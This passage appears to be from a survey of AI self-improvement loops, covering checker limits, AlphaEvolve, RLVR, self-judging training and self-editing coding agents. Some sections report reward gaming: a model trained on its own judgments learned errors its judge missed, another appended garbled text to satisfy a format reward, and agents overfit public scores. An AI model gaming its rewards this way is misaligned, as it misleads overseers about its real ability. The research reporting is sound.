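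Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also passes 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. On each try, the system submits a right answer, submits a wrong one, or rejects a wrong one.

- The answer is right and passes, with probability 0.30.
- The answer is wrong and passes, with probability $0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.
- The answer is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability 0.63.

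The chance that at least one of the eight answers passes is $1 - 0.63^8 \approx 0.975$. Of the answers that pass, $0.30/0.37$, or about 81%, are right. The system therefore submits a right answer $0.975 \times 0.81 \approx 79\%$ of the time.

More tries raise the first factor toward 1, but they don't affect the second. Even with a million tries, the accuracy levels off at about 81%, because a wrong answer that passes ends the search just as a right one does. For a model that is right with probability $p$ and a checker that passes a fraction $f$ of wrong answers, the limit is

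$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

This limit falls quickly on harder tasks. If the model is right only 3% of the time, the same checker caps accuracy at 24%, whereas a perfect checker would still let accuracy approach 100% with enough tries. A checker that seems adequate on easy problems can therefore be too unreliable for problems that need many tries.

Assuming that tries are independent tends to overstate how much retrying helps. If the model always solves 30 of 100 problems and never solves the other 70, it will still solve only 30% after eight tries, however good the checker is. Informative feedback can help here by raising $p$ on later tries, which also raises the limit. However, when a model judges its own work, the blind spot that caused an error may also keep it from catching that error.

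### From answers to programs

The same loop can run for thousands of rounds if the answer is a program and the evaluator is code that runs it. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024, had a language model rewrite a function inside a fixed program and kept the functions that scored well. It found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any known before. A cap set is a set of points on a particular kind of grid with no three on a line.

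AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extended this from single functions to whole programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works.

1. A person writes instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator that gives any program a score.
2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and combines them with a prompt.
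3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator checks and scores it.
5. The best correct programs enter the database, and the next round draws from it.

The database also preserves some variety, so that the search isn't limited to variants of one program. The starting program is typically naive. In mathematics, each program encodes a possible solution, such as a construction that should be as large as possible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new constructions that AlphaEvolve found this way.

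The best-known result from Google's AlphaEvolve is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which applied a method from 1969 twice, needed 49. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses of AlphaEvolve, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the low-level routines that multiply matrices. Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine benchmarks.

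People still do much of the work by specifying what the evaluator should check. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to write down, so that AlphaEvolve would find valid solutions. The evaluator was an imperfect checker that passed programs the experts did not want, and further search would not have fixed that.

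*AIDE* (2025) arranges the loop as a tree containing every script the system has tried. Each branch is an attempt to improve on an earlier script. A search policy picks the script to work on next. The model then reads a summary of earlier attempts and their scores, and drafts a new script, fixes a bug or refines a script that looks promising.

All of these systems improve a program without changing the model or the search procedure that improves it. The proposals may get better during a run, because the prompts contain better programs and more results to learn from. But a new problem starts with the same model and search procedure, without anything learned on the last one.

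### Karpathy's loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published autoresearch, a very small version of the idea. A coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model. Each training run lasts five minutes and is scored in validation bits per byte, which measures how well the trained model predicts text held back from training (lower is better). *Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes a loop in which the agent makes a change, saves it with the version-control tool git and runs the training. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the last version it kept. If the run crashes, the agent may try a fix or move on.

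The agent cannot edit the code that computes the score. A person can still change how the agent looks for improvements by revising its written instructions.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. The loop had compared hundreds of scripts on one validation metric, so some of the measured gain could have been luck or specific to five-minute runs of a tiny model. The speed-up on the larger model is more informative because it suggests that a good part of that gain was real.

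Critics objected that companies had automated this kind of search for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. Both points are fair. The agent can propose changes that nobody listed in advance, but its rule of keeping whatever improves the score is old.

Karpathy's loop automates the developer's search for a better training setup. It is an outer loop for the small model, while the agent is applying generate-evaluate-refine to a script. Kahn makes the same distinction, noting that the agent tunes the training setup of a different and much less capable model, not its own. The agent's weights and tools are the same when it proposes the 700th change as when it proposed the first, and the only difference is that it has a longer record of results to read.

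### When the program helps train the next model

The case is less clear when the improved program is part of the infrastructure that supports the improver. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to write code, and Google has applied it to the software that trains Gemini. Novikov and colleagues report that it made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Chen, Wang and Qu cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development.

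Within one run, AlphaEvolve improves a routine while its weights and harness stay the same. But if Google trains the next Gemini with the faster routine and then runs AlphaEvolve on the new model, an improvement that the system found will have helped to produce the model that now powers it.

Whether this is a self-improvement loop depends on what counts as the system. If the system is AlphaEvolve and its current model, the faster routine is an output that doesn't improve the system itself. If the system is Google's whole development process, this is a self-improvement loop, though a slow one in which people decide what to train and when to switch models.

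AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time would count as recursive self-improvement only if it also made the next model better at making such improvements. The cut itself delivers much the same model slightly sooner. Google could use the saving to train for longer, but 1% more training is unlikely to make a noticeable difference, and even ten such savings in a row would shorten training by less than 10%. The next model may well write much better code, but mostly because of other changes that researchers made to its data, design and training. Crediting AlphaEvolve would require comparing that model with one trained on the same budget without the faster routine.

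The argument is stronger for a routine that also runs whenever the model generates code. Improving such a routine would let AlphaEvolve test more candidates for the same money, and a swap test with a fixed budget would show this gain even if the model were no more capable. Developers can also use a refined answer as training data, which would affect the next model much more directly.

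## Training a model on tasks and answers it produces itself

A refined answer helps with later tasks only if the system keeps something from it, which it can do by updating the model's weights. In the most common hybrid of refinement and training, a model generates many answers, an evaluator discards the bad ones, and gradient-based training makes the model more likely to produce the remaining ones.

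The coding agent could attempt each of 1,000 practice faults up to five times, while a script saves every repair that passes the tests. Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, would then make the agent more likely to produce those repairs. If this works, the agent will solve some faults on the first attempt that used to take it three or four. The developers run the extra attempts once, during training, rather than on every later task.

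Training becomes a self-improvement loop when the new model generates the answers for another round. This loop differs from the tool-rewriting loop because its evaluator accepts or rejects individual answers rather than whole new versions of the agent.

### From expert iteration to checkable rewards

Anthony, Tian and Barber described such a loop in 2017 under the name expert iteration, using the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves quickly but not very well. A tree search uses the network to explore many continuations and finds better moves, but needs much more computation. The network then learns to imitate the search, and the next search finds even better moves because it uses the improved network.

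Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to language models in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner.

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set.
2. The system keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the system reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, the system keeps the reasoning and removes the hint.
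4. The system fine-tunes the original model on everything it kept, and the resulting model generates the next round.

On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a model with six billion parameters scored 72.5% when trained to reason before answering and 60.0% when trained to answer directly. A model thirty times larger that answered directly scored 73.0%. The training set supplied the answers but almost none of the reasoning. Because the filter checks only the answer, it also keeps bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

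Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made training on a model's own answers a standard stage of model development, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous in 2025. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches a known solution or passes the unit tests, and 0 otherwise (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). Training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, and the model keeps generating new answers as it changes.

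Developers also mix the two styles. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by RLVR until its reasoning became very long. They then took the shortest correct solution to each problem, had the model cut the redundant parts, fine-tuned the original model on these shortened solutions and resumed RLVR from there.

### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

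Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's success rate on the question is

$$p(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi$ equals $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

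$$\nabla p(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own answers. Fine-tuning on a right answer follows the gradient of its log-probability. A wrong answer has $r = 0$ and contributes nothing, as if the filter had removed it. So a step of filtered fine-tuning raises the success rate on average.

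A test suite has no gradient, but a model can still be trained on its results. Training differentiates the model's probability of writing the answer, then multiplies the resulting update by 1 if the answer passes the tests or by 0 if it fails.

The equality is exact only while the answers come from the current weights. STaR takes many training steps on one batch, so its later steps use answers from an older version of the model.

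Take two questions, the first of which, question A, the model solves 20% of the time. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that question A has only two possible answers and that a single weight $s$ sets the chance of the right one, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $s$ is $1 - p = 0.8$. Since 20% of the answers pass the filter, the average update is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, which equals the derivative of the success rate, $dp/ds = p(1-p)$. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the success rate from 20% to about 22.7%. The model then produces right answers more often, and the next step is larger.

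Because the model never solves question B, the filter keeps none of its answers, so the average update is zero and stays zero after a thousand more rounds. A real language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice "never" means too rarely to appear in the samples. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a developer who samples eight answers per round will see a correct one about once every 125,000 rounds.

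The model can still improve on question B indirectly. It uses the same weights to answer both questions, so practice on A may teach it something it also needs for B. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what it could do before training. Training can also penalise failed answers instead of ignoring them, which moves probability toward answers the model has not yet tried.

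### When the model must judge its own answers

STaR and RLVR both need an outside source of right answers. Without one, the model can grade its own work, and the result depends on whether it judges better than it writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. For a model $f$ that writes the answers and a model $g$ that filters them,

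$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - J(f),$$

where $J$ is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are right. In the earlier example of a model that was right 30% of the time, about 81% of the answers that passed the imperfect checker were right, so the gap was 51 points. A checker that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, and training on its choices teaches nothing about correctness.

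If the new model copies the filtered answers with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, its quality exceeds the old model's by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models, using the same model as both $f$ and $g$. The smallest models had almost no gap on maths problems, even where they got a fair share of answers right. With some ways of judging, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with pretraining computation.

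The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers added less than a third of a percentage point. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for recognising the correct answer.

On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26% but did nothing for the three smaller ones. This is surprising because checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in, but filtering only helps a model that can carry out the check.

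Repeating the loop brought rapidly diminishing returns in Song and colleagues' experiments on grade-school maths. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for small and large models. Some of the first-round gain came only from fine-tuning the models to put their answers in the format the grader expected.

### Sharpening

A model can learn from its own output even though no new information enters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this in terms of computation. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, so it may rarely produce the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Finding that answer can be extremely hard, while scoring a given answer is easy. They use the term "sharpening" for training that concentrates a model's output on the answers that the model itself scores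 highly.

In the simplest version, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on those answers without telling it which were right. Compared with the usual method of always choosing the most likely next piece of text, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% in relative terms on competition maths problems, 12.5% on logic questions and 1.8% on grade-school maths. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the training settings and reported the best version saved during each run.

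High probability is also an imperfect sign of quality. Short answers tend to have higher probability than long ones, and in some cases choosing the most probable of many samples favoured answers that skipped the reasoning and gave worse results.

The theory includes a limit similar to the one in question B. Fine-tuning on selected samples works only if the original model produces the best answer often enough for it to turn up among the samples. If that answer has a probability of one in 1,000, finding it takes on the order of 1,000 samples. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the need for so many samples, but only under assumptions about the model's structure.

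### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If training only sharpens a model, it makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ shows roughly how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

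Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when the number of attempts per problem, $k$, was small, but the original models solved more when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version at $k = 128$.

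Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2% before training, then 90% and 0% after. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from over 99% to 50%. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right, but can stop the model from producing a right answer that is rarer than a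 wrong one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@k can hide real gains. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If just one is right, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8 and pass@256 is almost 100%, so further practice on that problem can't add to what the model is able to solve, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. In their main experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

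In the same study, some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and penalising the failures, raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

Their final method, which directs most of the training to such problems, left pass@256 within half a percentage point of the original model's score on three benchmarks. On the fourth, a competition with 30 problems, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. It is also hard to know whether a newly solved problem was beyond the original model's ability, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

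Ring-Zero tested the same question on a much larger model. Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy kept rising. They conclude that discovery precedes sharpening. But they describe the discoveries as patterns already dormant in the original model, and argue that reinforcement learning cannot supply a concept or proof technique missing from pretraining.

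A small model gave a similar mix of results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on grade-school maths. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three problems out of 128. They also planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, and Bangera and Gupta take this as evidence of sharpening. The evidence is suggestive but limited, as it concerns one kind of internal signal and the first checkpoint came 200 steps into training.

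As of late 2026, the claim that RLVR always shrinks the range of problems a model can solve no longer holds. The effect depends on the model, the problems and the length of training. Sharpening still explains most of the measured gains, and most of the evidence for new abilities involves answers that the original model may already have been able to give, though very rarely.

The distinction also matters less for agents than for single problems. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61%. The agent could already do each step, but the added reliability gives it what is, in practice, a new ability.

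### Models that set their own problems

All this training needs problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for the model. In zero-data self-play, the model writes them itself. Two systems from 2025 show the main design choices.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues used one model in two roles. As the setter, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The interpreter rejects programs that crash or give different results when rerun, and checks the solver's answers.

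The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The setter's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar{r}$ over several attempts: it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and $1 - \bar{r}$ otherwise. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns the setter 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125, so the setter gains most from problems that are very hard but still possible. Starting from a seven-billion-parameter coding model, the method raised the average score on programming and maths benchmarks by about 10 points, although it trained the model only on code.

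*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes maths problems in ordinary language, so no interpreter can compute the answers. The Solver answers each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the official one. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

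$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

less a penalty for problems that resemble each other. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. This is a sensible target, because the update in the two-answer example, $p(1-p)$, is also largest at one half.

The weakness is that the Solver's majority vote is least reliable on problems where it is evenly split. Checks with a stronger model showed that label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the problems became harder. The Solver still improved overall, with a four-billion-parameter model gaining about 6.5 points on maths benchmarks.

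Absolute Zero avoids this because the interpreter's answers stay correct however hard the problems become, but this requires every problem to be a program that can run.

### Writing the training material

A model can also write text to train on, rather than problems to solve. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which rewards a model for writing text that improves it when it trains on that text.

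1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage.
2. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edits that led to the best answers become training data for the model that writes self-edits.

The fourth step is filtered fine-tuning again, but the reward measures how much a model improves after fine-tuning on the text. Before any training, a seven-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passages alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding notes written by the untrained model raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write self-edits, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

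SEAL comes closer than STaR or RLVR to recursive self-improvement, because the model learns how to produce useful training. The researchers still fixed the outer procedure and supplied the passages and questions. Such a loop would also be hard to run for long, because each self-edit needs its own fine-tuning run, which took 30 to 45 seconds, and the model forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

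### Collapse and the drifting judge

When a model trains on its own output without a filter, errors accumulate and rare material disappears. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. Each generation predicted real text less well, but the decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original data in the training set.

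Sampling alone can make a model trained on generated data lose rare phrases. If a phrase makes up 1% of a model's output and the next model learns from 100 samples, the phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. A model that learns only from those samples cannot recover it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, avoided collapse.

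Filtering can also fail when the model judges its own answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a four-billion-parameter model answer grade-school maths problems, judge its answers without seeing the solutions, and train to prefer the ones it had accepted. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but a hidden check against the true solutions showed that accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

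The failure shows up in the generation-verification gap, measured here as the difference in accuracy between accepted answers and all answers. The rates that Zhou reports for one run imply that about 28% of accepted answers were right at the start, compared with 21% of all answers. After training, the figures were about 21% and 20%. Filtering had lost most of its small advantage because the model had learned to make the kind of mistake its judge could not detect. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

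Zhou repeated the training with the true solutions in place of the judge. The inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward had caused it. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review also helped. It then accepted only 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the solution.

The damage was smaller where the model was already accurate. A judge can inflate the score only by accepting wrong answers, so if a model is 84% accurate, its judged score can exceed its accuracy by at most 16 points. In Zhou's experiment with such a model, the difference was 9 points.

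Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated improvement tends to be greater with stronger evaluators. But outside verification mainly filters out wrong answers. The models that Yue and colleagues studied lost variety even though their rewards came from known solutions and unit tests, because filtering for correctness does nothing to preserve a second way of solving a problem.

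A check can judge answers correctly and still miss other faults in a response. In one of Tang and colleagues' early experiments, the reward required only a loosely specified format, and the model learned to append endless garbled text after its answer. They fixed this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly.

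## The outer loop that tests a system and keeps changes to it

STaR can check each answer against a known solution. But when a coding agent rewrites one of its own tools, such as its file editor, there is no correct version to compare the new one with, so the loop has to test the whole modified agent.

### One round of the loop

Zhou and colleagues write the system at round $t$ as $A_t = (M_t, H_t)$, where $M_t$ is its language models, including their weights, and $H_t$ is its harness. Each round has three steps.

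1. The current system produces a candidate, $\tilde{A}_t = P(A_t)$, often using its logs and earlier results. In the tool-rewriting example, the candidate is the agent with a new file-editing tool.
2. An assessment $F$ pairs the candidate with feedback, $F(\tilde{A}_t) = (\tilde{A}_t, f_t)$. The feedback may be a score, such as 44 tasks solved out of 100, or a list of failed tests or a written comment.
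3. A retention step $R$ uses the feedback to decide which system starts the next round, $A_{t+1} = R(A_t, (\tilde{A}_t, f_t))$.

If $g$ is the number of tasks solved, the rule in the example is

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_t & \text{if } g(\tilde{A}_t) > g(A_t), \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a method that only refines answers, $A_{t+1} = A_t$ however good the answer becomes.

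Loops differ in how they decide which changes to keep. Zhou and colleagues list some that keep every change without a performance test, some that check only whether the new code compiles, and others that require a higher benchmark score or weigh gains against running costs. One system replays the same cases with the old and new versions, and keeps a change if it finds at least one case that improves and none that gets worse.

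A rule based only on the score can discard useful changes. Zhou and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent whose web searches for papers keep failing. Its logs omit the parameters of each request, so in one round it edits the logging code to record them. The searches still fail, but the new logs show that the search tool does not accept the agent's date format, and the agent corrects the format in the next round. A loop that kept only changes that raised the score would have rejected the logging change, and the agent would have lacked the evidence it needed for the fix.

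The formula $P(A_t)$ also allows a retained change to affect how the system produces later candidates. Liu and colleagues make this explicit by giving the improver its own round number:

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is the thing being improved, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback, and $I^{(k)}$ is the improver, in the broad sense of the word. A loop in which $I^{(k)}$ never changes is not recursive.

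### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* applies this loop to an agent that does machine-learning research. The system, AIDE², starts from a simplified version of AIDE, which searches a tree of scripts.

In the inner loop, the research agent $a$ works on one task by writing a series of programs. Its $i$-th program depends on the earlier ones and their public scores:

$$x_i = a\big(x_{<i},\, r^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\big).$$

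The agent continues until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on model calls and on running its programs. It then chooses one program to submit. A scoring script grades this program on private data that the agent never sees, and the agent's grade is the average over $N$ tasks:

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_j),$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the program it submitted for task $j$. In practice, the agent attempts each task several times, and the grade averages over those runs. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, puzzles like those in programming contests, and the design of harnesses for other agents.

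The outer loop has the same structure, with whole agents in place of programs:

$$a_k = a^{\text{out}}\big(a_{<k},\, g(a_{<k})\big).$$

The outer agent $a^{\text{out}}$ reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the incumbent's code. The rewritten agent replaces the incumbent only if it earns a higher private grade.

The private grade penalises an agent that tailors its programs to the public scores. Suppose the incumbent submits a program that scores 0.90 in public and 0.70 in private, while a rewritten agent submits one that scores 0.85 and 0.80. The rewritten agent gets the better grade despite its lower public score. In practice, about a quarter of the rewrites that received a grade and lost had beaten the incumbent on the public scores.

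The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from winning just by using more resources. An agent can still try more programs, but only by making each attempt use less of the budget. The final agent did so by replacing the full history of earlier programs in its prompts with a short summary. By the end of a run, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's on two of the outside benchmarks. The final agent also had a new search policy.

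### What eight days of rewriting achieved

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's human-built production agent on the same measure. In two more complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average. The researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by luck. The four outside benchmarks are better evidence of a real gain because they played no part in choosing the rewrites. Higher scores are better on all four, and the table gives one standard error after each score.

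| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest puzzles) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases, % improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
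| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It also clearly beat the production agent on ALE-Bench, where the starting agent was already about as good as the production agent. Its leads over the production agent on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores, so these results are best read as ties.

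WeatherBench 2 is the most interesting case because weather forecasting is unlike anything in the selection tasks. Both evolved agents found the same family of improvements to the forecasting program's numerical methods in all three runs, while the production agent found a comparable solution in at most one run. The advantage is large, but it comes from a single task.

The last two accepted rewrites brought no consistent benefit outside the loop. The agent from step 47 scored slightly higher than the final agent on two benchmarks and slightly lower on FML-Bench. The final agent had a clear lead only on ALE-Bench.

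All of these gains came from changes to the research agent's harness. Neither model's weights changed, and neither did the outer agent that rewrote the harness. The run therefore produced a better research agent, but it does not by itself show a better improver. It counts as a self-improvement loop only if the two agents are treated as one system, because the outer agent never used the changes it wrote. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried an evolved agent in the outer role, but the result was inconclusive.

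### Coding agents that edit their own code

In two systems from 2025, the agent that writes the changes is also the agent being changed. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presents one of them, SICA, which repeats a two-step cycle. A script runs the newest version of the agent on a set of benchmarks and stores the results. The best version so far then reads the record of all earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes it into its own code, which produces the next version.

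"Best" here means the highest utility, which combines the benchmark score $s$, the cost $c$ in dollars and the time $\tau$ in seconds:

$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\tau}{300}\right)\right).$$

If the agent runs out of time, it gets half of this value. An agent that solves a task for \$2 in 120 seconds scores $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85$. An agent that gives a wrong answer instantly and at no cost scores 0.5, the same as one that solves the task but uses the full \$10 and almost all of the 300 seconds. The loop therefore selected for fast, cheap agents as much as for accurate ones.

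SICA mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Over 15 rounds, its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The model calls cost about \$7,000 in total. The score dropped from 44% to 27% in round 13, but the next edit started from the best earlier version, and the score reached its peak one round later.

With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the ups and downs may be noise, but a rise of 36 points is too large to be explained that way. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. The first version of the agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, but the agent soon wrote tools that changed just the relevant part. The researchers also acknowledge that the five-minute limit had probably lowered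 the initial scores. Some of the increase may therefore reflect tasks that the model could already have solved with more time.

The method helped little on tasks that depend mostly on reasoning. In a separate experiment with competition maths and graduate-level science questions, the first version of the agent averaged 76%, and later versions barely improved on it. The reasoning model inside the agent, when used alone, scored 87% on the maths and 79% on the science. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps in the harness interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

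The Darwin Gödel Machine also has an agent edit its own code, but it does not always start from the best version. Zhang and colleagues describe the following cycle.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a new version.
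4. The new version attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest versions go on to a total of 200.
5. The system adds the new version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Under this last rule, the logging change in Zhou and colleagues' example would have survived, but many changes do not. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects figures from the published experiments, in which only 51.3% of the versions generated on SWE-bench could still edit code.

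The rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench was measured on tasks that the loop had also used to compare versions. On Polyglot, the corresponding score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Testing an agent on the benchmark that its run did not use is a fairer measure of improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. The agents had discovered useful tools, such as ones for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and the practice of writing several repairs and having a model choose among them.

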